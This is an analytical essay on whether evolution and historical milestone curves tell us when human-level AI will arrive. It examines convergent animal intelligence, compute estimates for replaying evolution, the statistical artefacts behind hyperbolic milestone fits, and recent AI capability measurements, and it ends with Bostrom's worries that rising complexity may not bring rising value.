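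Shared ancestry is also a smaller problem for engineers than for people who hope to find aliens. Aliens would not have inherited our neurons, but engineers can study neurons and copy what seems useful.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The best cases of convergence in intelligence come from animals distantly related to us. Shulman and Bostrom discuss octopuses, whose last common ancestor with people lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, and its other descendants include earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and people last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our lineage about 100 million years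 ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass a mirror test of self-recognition.

Biologists are still working out how far bird and mammal intelligence arose separately. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the cortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters of cells. Yet *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, match chimpanzees, with brains of about 400 grams, on many tests. It also lists four features that evolved independently in the two groups and may be necessary for complex thought, including large numbers of neurons in areas that combine information and a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex.

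Other findings suggest that birds and mammals inherited more in common. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes layers and columns in birds' brains like those of the mammalian cortex, though only in areas that process the senses. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (2026), a study of birds' visual pathways, reports that birds, reptiles and mammals have kept most of the same types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other cells, while the excitatory neurons of the forebrain have diverged. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) emphasizes how much of the cell machinery has stayed the same despite differences in anatomy, and says that models of how the forebrain evolved still conflict. On this evidence, birds and mammals evolved different circuits from partly the same cells, which gives some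 support to Lineweaver's point about common switches.

### What convergence leaves open

The intelligence of crows, octopuses and elephants, like echolocation in bats, is partly free of observer selection. If evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system took extraordinary luck, we would expect it to have happened only in our own ancestry.

To estimate roughly how much this helps, suppose someone gives a 20 per cent probability to each of three barriers: one before the common ancestor with a nervous system, one between that ancestor and crow-like abilities, and one between those abilities and ours. The remaining 40 per cent is for no barrier at all. If convergence rules out the middle barrier and is equally likely under the other possibilities, the probability of no barrier rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and the probability of each remaining barrier rises from 20 to 25 per cent.

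In a set of slides, Shulman draws the same conclusion from animal intelligence. Either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or a hard step separates us from crows and octopuses, or the common ancestor already had a rare kind of nervous system that later brains could build on. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Similarly, an obscure trait inherited from that ancestor might have made large brains possible.

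The gap between crows and people is harder to assess, because no other lineage has reached human-level ability. That may be only weak evidence that the gap was difficult to cross. If the first lineage to cross it prevented others from doing so, as Mills and colleagues suggest, observers would usually find themselves alone even if crossing it was easy.

If there were seven hard steps, the hard-steps model gives a less than 1 per cent chance that two of them fell within the 6 million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step occurred in that period, but a single hard step would be enough to make human-level intelligence rare.

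Drawing conclusions about machines from animals is also difficult because a crow's brain might work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thinking, just as enlarging a chess program couldn't turn it into a general reasoner.

### What blind evolution did, engineers can do

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared building AI with learning to fly. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people built aircraft, and he thought that animal intelligence should give engineers similar confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more briefly in 2010: evolution produced human intelligence without a miracle, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too before long. Shulman and Bostrom separate its assumptions:

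1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
3. If this was not hard for evolution, building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do so before long.

The argument does not need a trend in brain size, because a species that became intelligent through a random walk would support the first premise as well as one that became intelligent through selection. "Not hard" in the second premise means that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. We cannot infer this directly from Earth's history because of observer selection. Flight evolved several times, so it is a safer analogy for the abilities of crows than for ours.

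Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth premise. The third needs evidence about engineers, which evolution can't provide. It is also awkward to rely on, because someone with enough confidence in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that evolution found extremely hard, and so wouldn't need the rest of the argument.

### Replaying evolution on a computer

Another version of the argument avoids the comparison with human ingenuity. If intelligence was not hard to evolve, engineers could produce it by running artificial evolution on a fast enough computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast that computer would have to be.

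One estimate of the computing power needed to replay evolution starts from the number of neurons instead of the number of animals, because simulating brains would probably take most of the computation. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This is deliberately high, since many insects have only a few thousand neurons. Another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, so it would simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ seconds of neuron activity every second. The computing power required then depends on how detailed the simulation is.

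| Model of the neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1,200,000 | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. It would require simulating each neuron with only a thousandth of an operation per second, and their least demanding model needs at least one.

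The correction strengthens their conclusion that the replay was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer in their comparison performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they expected ordinary computers to become ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10³¹ would take about 100 years and reaching 10³⁴ about 120.

Engineers could greatly reduce the computing needed to evolve intelligence by selecting only for it. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites. It also often favours less intelligence, because large brains use energy and delay maturity, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether such savings would cut the total computing by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. The total could also rise. Simulating a realistic world might take far more computing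 than simulating the brains in it, and if only one living planet in a million produces intelligence, engineers should expect to need about a million replays.

Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. One of her six "biological anchors" was the computation that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past had performed, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave this anchor 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast, since engineers might well succeed with much less computation. Her figure supports the correction to Shulman and Bostrom's range. A computer that performs 10³⁴ operations per second for a year completes about 3 × 10⁴¹, close to her total, whereas one at 10³¹ would complete hundreds of times fewer than her total.

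### The argument in late 2026

AI systems now write working software, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and discuss almost any subject. Researchers can test these abilities without using animal neuron counts, and measurements of how fast the systems improve are much better evidence about the near future than those counts are.

Engineers also reached these abilities without anything like a replay of evolution. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 200 trillion times fewer than Cotra's evolution anchor. This does not show that intelligence was easy to evolve, because language models learn from text written by people, whose intelligence had already evolved. For the same reason, their success is weak evidence about how often intelligence arises on other planets.

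Existing AI systems are stronger evidence about the gap between crows and people, which convergent evolution left open. If a hard step separated the two, engineers have still built machines that use language and do mathematics, abilities that no other animal has developed to anything like the human degree.

The order in which AI has progressed also weakens the third premise, which treats what was hard for evolution as a guide to what will be hard for engineers. Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that abstract reasoning is easier to build into machines than perception and movement, and suggested that these older skills seem easy only because evolution has had so long to refine them. AI systems were solving research problems in mathematics while robots still struggled with unfamiliar objects that a crow could handle.

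The evolutionary argument is still useful for abilities that machines lack. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. A physical system can therefore learn that efficiently, even if engineers do not yet know how to build one.

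## Dating AI by extrapolating curves of milestones

Even if the evolution of brains shows that people can build intelligent machines, it gives no date. Some big historians and futurists have tried to estimate one from a milestone curve, a graph of how quickly chosen turning points in history follow one another. The turning points get closer together toward the present, and a formula fitted to the two best-known lists of them reaches an infinite rate of change in 2027 or 2029.

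### From gaps to a rate

Kurzweil drew several of these graphs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In one, he plotted the time from each event to the next in a list of 27 milestones that Modis had compiled from encyclopaedias, museum timelines and popular science. The list starts with the birth of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, and ends with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dated to 1995.

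The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 events without knowing of Modis's list, and calculated the rate of milestones by dividing one by the gap between each event and the next. For example, Modis puts the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000, and the next milestone, which covers modern physics, radio and cars, 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the rate at the Industrial Revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year.

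Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, calculated these rates for Modis's list and fitted a curve to them, a result he first published in 2018:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. For the Industrial Revolution, which Modis dates to 1775, the formula gives 2.054/254, or 0.0081 milestones a year. For the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, it gives one milestone in 1.95 billion years, and the next event on the list comes 2 billion years later. Panov's list gives nearly the same curve, 1.886/(2027 − t). R², the share of the variation that each formula accounts for, is 0.999 for both lists.

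This is hyperbolic growth, which has the form C/(T − t) and reaches infinity at the date T. The rate of milestones doubles whenever the time left before T halves. On Korotayev's curve, the rate is about one milestone a century 200 years before T and about ten a century 20 years before it. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but exponential growth never reaches infinity, and Korotayev shows that an exponential curve fits the list much less well.

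An R² of 0.999 does not show that the predicted date is accurate to within a few years. The R² is calculated on the logarithms of the rates, which rise more than a hundred-million-fold over the list, so even large errors barely lower it. On Modis's list, for example, the gap between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens* is 1.6 million years, but the formula gives 1.1 million.

The fit depends even less on T, the date of the singularity. For an event 11,000 years ago, 2029 and 2100 are almost equally far away, so only the last few milestones help determine T. We can see this by choosing T by hand, keeping the same type of curve and refitting the constant to Modis's list.

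| Year of infinite change (T) | R² |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2050 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 0.9981 |

The list fits a singularity in 2000, the year from which Modis counted back, almost as well as one in 2029. The date also depends on the method of analysis. Panov put the singularity in 2004 using his own list, while Korotayev analysed the same list differently and got 2027.

### Opposite forecasts from the same curve

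Taken literally, Korotayev's curve for Modis's list gives a rate of about one milestone on the scale of the Industrial Revolution per year in December 2026, and his curve for Panov's list gives one every two weeks. None of the three men expects this, but they disagree about what will happen instead.

Kurzweil expects runaway technological change. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about 30 years before his book came out. Drum extended its line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called this "utterly invalid". The chart's time axis is logarithmic and counts back from the present, so it can't extend into the future, and he said the chart's only purpose was to show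 that change had sped up in the past. He expects a profound transformation of human abilities in 2045, but by his own account that date comes from the falling price of computing, not from the chart's milestones, which run from the Milky Way to the Internet.

Korotayev thinks a slowdown has already begun, because the growth of world population and output stopped accelerating in about 1973. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, also expects a slowdown, in which progress would continue at a steadier pace that gives societies more time to adapt.

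In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses 14 milestones, from the taming of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. He assumes that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each one adds is then proportional to one divided by that time, which is Panov's rate. Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve to the first 13 values, since AI has no value because the next milestone hasn't happened yet. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI. It puts the next milestone around 2050, with longer gaps after that. That milestone may be a cluster that includes bioengineering and quantum computing.

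None of Modis's 13 values lies beyond the peak. The last four gaps on his list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the pace was still rising at the last measured point. He chose a bell shape because he thinks complexity in general rises and then falls. Any bell-shaped curve fitted to rising data will eventually turn down. He also plots the values against each milestone's place in the sequence instead of its date, so adding or dropping one event would move the peak.

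A curve that will keep accelerating, one that will level off and one that will peak can look almost the same on the way up. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what causes the acceleration and whether that cause will last, which a list of dates doesn't provide.

### Why almost any list gives a hyperbola

The formula may also tell us little about the past. Suppose that each event on a list lies r times nearer to some date T than the event before it. If an event happened D years before T, the next happened D/r years before T, so the gap between them is D − D/r, or D(1 − 1/r). The rate is one divided by the gap:

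rate = [1 / (1 − 1/r)] / D

If each event on a list is closer to a date T than the one before by a constant factor r, the rate of events follows a hyperbola with its singularity at T, whatever the events were. A list of events in one village's history, dated 640, 320, 160, 80 and 40 years before 2029, has r = 2 and gives a rate of exactly 2/(2029 − t). Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to r of about 1.95, so his formula describes a list on which each event is roughly half as far from 2029 as the one before.

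The constant depends mostly on how many events the compiler chose. Modis covered 10 billion years with 27 events, which requires an average r of about 2.1. If he had dropped every other event, r would have been about 4.5 and the constant about 1.3, but the curve would still have been a hyperbola with its singularity near the present.

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, found the same effect in the early universe. He listed its phases, from the first instant after the Big Bang to the formation of stars like the Sun, and fitted a curve on which the rate falls as 0.549 divided by the time since the Big Bang. The R² was 0.999996, which he concedes is too good and follows from the type of data and the definition of the rate. The quark epoch, for example, lasted from a trillionth of a second to ten millionths of a second after the Big Bang. Because it started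 so close to zero, its length is almost the same as its end time, and its midpoint is about half of that. Korotayev divided one by the length and plotted the result at the midpoint, so the rate had to be about 0.5 divided by the time. The same is true of most other phases in the table.

He suggests a better test, which is to number the events and check whether their dates form a geometric sequence, meaning that each date is a fixed multiple of the last. Data can at least fail this test. For the early universe, R² drops to 0.97, and each event's date is on average about 40 million times that of the one before.

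Modis and Panov produced their curves separately, which is the strongest reason to take them seriously. They had no sources in common, and Panov relied mostly on Russian ones. Korotayev had doubted their choice of events and dates, but changed his mind when both lists gave nearly the same formula. However, the lists hardly match for the long stretch between the first land animals and our own species. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, which Panov leaves out.

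But if each compiler chose events at intervals that shrank by a roughly constant ratio, both lists had to give a hyperbola with a singularity near the compiler's own time. The differences between the lists make this explanation more likely, because a shared habit of spacing would produce the same curve from almost any events. If the acceleration were a feature of particular events, two lists of different events should not agree so well.

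### Memory as an explanation

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2006, after making his own list, that two people might share such a habit because of how people remember the past. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, bows and arrows appeared 256 lifetimes before, farming 128 and writing 64. The halving continues through Greek democracy, printing and the steam engine to the personal computer, half a lifetime before 2040. He thought every date was right to within about 10 per cent.

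He warned his readers not to trust it. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the singularity, so he had a motive to notice dates that fit the pattern. He also imagined a historian in 1525, who would have dated Western printing to about 1444, the European discovery of America to 48 years later, and the Reformation to about 24 years after that. By continuing to halve the intervals, the historian would have predicted that history would converge around 1540.

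Schmidhuber suggested that people, and the history books they write, give equal space to longer and longer periods the further back they go. For example, the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from four to eight. Picking one or two important events from each period then produces a list whose intervals shrink by a steady ratio toward the present, even if important events happened at a constant rate. He offered this as a conjecture and did not test it.

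The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, he too would have found a singularity just ahead of him.

Old histories could help test whether the shrinking gaps between milestones are an effect of memory. On Korotayev's curve, milestones in 1525 were arriving about 245 years apart, so if the curve is right, a chronicler then should have thought of the latest great changes as centuries old. If the gaps shrink because of memory, the milestones in histories written in 1525, 1800 and 1900 should get closer together toward the year each was written. Schmidhuber's historian is imaginary, but researchers could take real chronicles from those periods and ask people who have never seen a milestone curve to mark the most important events in each.

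Researchers could also choose events by a rule that doesn't depend on how important they seem now, such as the first fossil of each new level of nesting. McShea's dates for the levels of nesting roughly follow such a rule, but the dates stop hundreds of millions of years ago.

A prediction made in advance would be better still. Modis dated his last milestone to 1995, and on Korotayev's curve the next four should have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis's new list has only one event after 1995, the arrival of AI in 2023. A defender could fill the other three dates with gene editing, RNA vaccines or a recent AI system. Since almost any year has plausible candidates, the judges would need to pick the events without knowing which dates the curve requires.

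Change has still accelerated. Far more changed in a typical person's life between 1900 and 2000 than in any century of the Stone Age. But the evidence for this comes from counts of things such as people, goods and machines, and the lists of milestones add little to it.

### A population forecast that expired in 2026

Counting does not guarantee a good forecast either. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over almost two thousand years:

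population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Population is a much better quantity to extrapolate than a list of milestones, because each person counts equally, however well the year is remembered. The three researchers explained the curve's shape by arguing that people can cooperate against nature, so a larger population could support faster growth. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then N increases by N²/C a year for some constant C, which gives N = C/(T − t). With a constant growth rate, as in a colony of bacteria with plenty of food, growth would be exponential.

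Von Foerster's population formula reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the precise day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat" that would keep population finite, as a thermostat limits heat.

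| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | under 8 |

The formula predicted world population well for three decades. In 1987 *Science* ran a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", one of several that the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby lists on his website. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) compared the formula with actual population figures and found that it held until the 1990s. The mechanism had already failed by then, because the growth rate had peaked at about 2.2 per cent a year in the 1960s, according to LePoire, and then fell as families had fewer children. The total kept up with the formula for another generation because the children born in the years of fast growth were having children of their own.

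In 1987 the formula still fit well, but a forecaster who also checked the growth rate, and asked why it was falling, could have known that the formula would fail.

The fit didn't determine the date well either. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, reports that a doomsday around 2100 also matches the historical figures reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17. Korotayev was struck that the population curve and Panov's list both pointed to 2027, but he wrote in his 2024 paper that coincidence must have played a large part.

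### A genome curve that starts before the Earth

Extrapolation can also fail in the other direction. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) measured the complexity of organisms by the length of their functional DNA, leaving out repeated sequences. They plotted this length on a logarithmic scale against the dates when groups such as bacteria, cells with nuclei, worms, fish and mammals arose. The points fell near a straight line, which means the length grew exponentially, doubling about every 376 million years.

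Sharov and Gordon then extended the line back to a genome of a single base pair, which they took as the start of life. This dated the origin of life to 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth from space. They defended the steady rate by arguing that new functions take a long time to evolve by trial and error, so early evolution could not have gone from simple molecules to bacteria in under 500 million years.

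Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2013), in *Life After Earth*, reanalysed the same data. The dates are uncertain, by perhaps 100 million years for mammals and as much as a billion for the first genomes of bacterial size. Random errors in dates make a fitted line too flat, so it reaches one base pair at too early a date. They estimated that the true slope was about 14 per cent steeper, and calculated the range within which a new data point should fall 95 per cent of the time. With the steeper slope, that range included an origin 4.5 billion years ago.

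Their best estimate was still older than the Earth. The slope would have to be 2.7 times steeper to bring the line to 4.5 billion years, which is more than their estimate of the dating errors can justify. The data therefore don't show whether life began on Earth or elsewhere. The more basic problem is the assumption that genomes grew at the same rate before the first data point as after it. The earliest organisms on the graph are bacteria that lived about 3.5 billion years ago, so the line runs for another 6 billion years without any data, through chemistry that nobody has observed. If genomes grew fast enough before the first bacteria, life could have begun on Earth.

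A milestone curve extended to 2029 covers far less time, but the change in the rate is just as extreme, from one milestone every few decades to infinitely many. Nobody has observed a society with rates in that range.

### Economic output

World output is the usual alternative to milestones for testing whether history is accelerating. Economists can estimate it for any year, even one without memorable events, so any acceleration it shows can't result from how remembered events are spaced.

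In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model included random shocks, and he used the data to estimate whether growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. It did, and in the model's median projection output became infinite in 2047. Roodman did not expect that to happen, but took it as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run. He showed that in a version of the model with limited natural resources, output can explode and then collapse. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model would have predicted.

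The researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned the data the same year, in an essay that asked whether economic history points towards a singularity. Estimates for ancient times are mostly rough guesses at population multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence. They are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up smoothly over thousands of years, as a hyperbola requires, or stayed slow until the Industrial Revolution and then jumped. If it jumped, economic history contains one or two large jumps, and a forecaster can't tell from them when another will come. Growth has not kept speeding up either. World output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, well below its rate in the 1960s.

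The disagreement matters for AI because the hyperbola has a mechanism. More people have more ideas, better ideas support more people, and the cycle speeds up. The cycle broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) made this argument and added that AI might restart the cycle by letting money buy more researchers directly. Growth could then speed up again, a prediction that doesn't depend on the earlier history of life. Economists could see the change in their statistics without a list of milestones.

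### Measuring AI itself

The most relevant measurements for forecasting the next few years are of AI itself. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew faster, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. Epoch AI expects that growth to slow as well.

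These growth rates are enormous but falling, whereas on a hyperbola the growth rate keeps rising until it becomes infinite. Companies can also only buy as many chips as factories, power stations and investors can support. Computing power is also only an input, so the same chips can yield more with better training methods and could yield less if useful data is scarce.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures results more directly by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one scale. On any one benchmark, each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, against 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). Epoch AI reported eight days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. The top score rose by about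 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, and the record of 174 beat that trend.

If the index kept rising by 14 points a year, the best model would score about 216 in November 2029. Nobody knows what such a model could do outside the tests, and whether it transformed society would depend partly on what firms, governments and users did with it. The trend covers only a couple of years, and the faster pace in the latest months could be the start of an acceleration or the effect of one unusually good model. Tests also become less useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones, and it can link old and new tests only through models scored on both.

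Even so, these measurements have advantages over milestone lists. Anyone can check next year whether the index has risen by 14 points, and critics can say which assumption they think is wrong, such as the supply of chips or the difficulty of the tests. Test scores and chip counts also don't change with how historians later see 2026.

### If transformative AI arrives around 2029

If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the year in which Korotayev's formula becomes infinite, how strongly that supports the curve will depend on how likely AI was to arrive then even if the curve is only an artefact.

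Someone who looked only at progress in AI, ignoring the milestones, might give a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives between 2027 and 2031, while someone who trusted the curve might give 60 per cent. By Bayes' rule, its arrival in that period would then double the odds in favour of the curve. If those odds started at 1 to 20, because the spacing of the events explains the fit so well, they would rise only to 1 to 10. The more confident people become from direct measurements that AI will soon be transformative, the less its arrival would support the curve.

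The match would also be much less precise than it looks. The table of refitted dates shows that Modis's list gives little basis for choosing between 2029 and 2050, and a list that ends near the present will usually give a singularity soon afterwards. The formula also implies an endless series of comparable changes at ever shorter intervals, which is far more than one transformative technology. Such a technology arriving around 2029 would fit Kurzweil's forecast, though he bases that on computing. It would be harder to reconcile with the views of Korotayev, who produced the 2029 date and expects global change to slow down around then, and Modis, who places the next great milestone around 2050.

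The late arrival of transformative AI would not refute the method either. If it came in 2060, a historian that year could add it to the list of milestones, drop a few events that no longer seemed important, and fit a hyperbola that reached infinity in about 2065.

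## Whether rising complexity would mean a good outcome

Even if a persistent cause has made life more complex throughout its history, and the same cause now acts on technology, we would still not know whether advanced AI will be good for people. People usually argue that it will be by pointing to past success. Life began without minds and now includes creatures that think, and in the past few centuries people have come to live longer, know more and produce more. Bostrom called the belief that this record is a good reason to expect evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, to keep leading somewhere desirable the "Panglossian view". The name comes from Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who insists through one disaster after another that all is for the best.

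Bostrom's first objection, that the success may have been luck, doesn't apply if the trend had a persistent cause. His second is that a good trend can end, even if it was nearly inevitable until now. He leaves out sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler, because he wants to know whether things could go badly while complexity kept rising.

Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, argues that believers in progress count the problems that technology solves and overlook the ones it creates. He gives the example of microscopic robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. If engineers invented such robots and then invented others to police them, the second invention would look like a triumph, but people would only be about as safe as they are now. Verdoux also points out that Bostrom listed 23 kinds of threat to humanity's whole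 future, compared with one or two before 1945. That count is weak evidence, because it depends on how finely Bostrom divided the threats, and four of the 23 are catch-all categories for unforeseen threats. But nuclear weapons are enough to make Verdoux's point, since they came from the same growth in knowledge that lengthened people's lives.

### Two futures in which complexity rises and value falls

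In Bostrom's first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, people learn to scan a brain in enough detail to run its mind on a computer. Some uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Later, engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind that handle arithmetic, language or planning, and to connect parts that came from different people. An uploaded person can then hire an arithmetic module to do the accounts instead of knowing arithmetic, and later hire other modules to put thoughts into words and make personal decisions. Some would rather think for themselves, which Bostrom compares to knitting your own cardigans, but they are less efficient and over time lose out to those who hire modules.

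The systems that win might be vast colonies of modules, far more intricate than a human mind. By McShea's measures, such a world could be more complex than ours, with more kinds of part and an extra level of nesting. It might also contain nobody who feels anything. Companies and states are already highly organised, but most of us assume they have no feelings of their own. We value them for what they do for people. A society that consisted only of such systems could be immensely rich, but Bostrom says it would in a sense be "uninhabited". He would not count replacing human bodies with machines as a loss in itself, since a conscious machine could matter as much as a person.

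In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but competition removes everything they do for its own sake. Games, friendship and music suited the conditions our ancestors lived in. In a different economy, the most successful worker might be one who never stops and wants only to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Trades could keep multiplying and organisations growing while every life in them got worse.

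Living conditions have improved for two centuries, which can make both scenarios seem far-fetched, but Bostrom thinks this improvement depends on a temporary mismatch between what people want and what would spread their genes. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly any men do. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, which is easier when couples choose small families and children take years to grow up. Uploaded people or AI systems could copy themselves almost at once. A population that doubled every week would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall until copying became unaffordable.

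Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on play and art surviving as ways to advertise ability. A peacock's tail is this kind of display, since it shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it. But much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves would not need mates. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly might take fewer resources than a display. Some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

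Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to think either future likely or to rule it out, which is enough to undermine confidence in a good outcome. His argument succeeds in this limited aim, because one coherent case in which complexity rises while value falls shows that rising complexity does not guarantee rising value.

### A single global decision-maker

If competition led towards one of these worlds, people could try to stop minds of the harmful kind from arising. Careful copying could eliminate random mutations, but nobody could foresee all the effects of minds learning, growing or combining their parts. Besides, some people alive today would willingly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom therefore prefers to change what competition rewards. A government could, for example, tax the hiring of modules and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives.

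He doubts that a free market would protect such minds by itself. Powerful competitors might rob them or lobby for favourable laws, and their own values might drift over the generations. Their survival is also a public good. A million people might all want minds like ours to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would spend the money on something else.

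A country that acted alone would fall behind rivals that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that everyone upheld. A singleton could control evolution because it would have no outside rivals, but this would also make a bad one hard to remove. Bostrom concedes that creating one may increase the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent, and he leaves open whether anyone should work towards one now.

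### Wright's case for cooperation

Bostrom thinks a singleton could eventually emerge, partly because political units have grown larger over history, and he cites Wright's *Nonzero* as a persuasive case for that trend. Wright finds hope in the same history. In *Robert Wright wrestles with the magnitude—and morality—of AI*, an interview about his 2026 book, he told Johnson that as technology drew people into larger networks, they became more willing to acknowledge the humanity of other groups, despite much backsliding. Complexity and value might rise together because people who gain from dealing with strangers have a motive to treat them decently.

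Wright hopes AI will push nations to cooperate further. He thinks climate change is too abstract to frighten people the way an enemy or a wild animal would, whereas AI seems almost alive. The world wars prompted governments to set up the League of Nations and then the United Nations, which he considers better designed, though he grants that neither entirely worked. In *Scaling Laws*, a 2026 podcast episode, Rozenshtein and Wright discussed the new forms of international governance that Wright thinks AI will require.

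Wright does not assume that rising complexity will lead to a good outcome. He told Johnson that his hopes sound crazy even to him, and that he was not arguing that success was "highly likely". In *The God Test*, he says the result may be apocalyptic if people fail to become better versions of themselves. He thinks the trend makes cooperation necessary, but that people may fail to cooperate.

### Accelerationists and the cosmic trend

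Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want AI to develop as fast as possible. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff Jezos is the online name of Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic. The two start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours things that copy themselves, then things clever enough to find more energy, then companies and states that compete for it. The movement's stated aim is to follow the "will of the universe" by helping intelligence spread to the stars, in machines if necessary. Judging by the programme notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon still began with the physics when he debated Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, in 2026. Buterin argued for accelerating more carefully,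 to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

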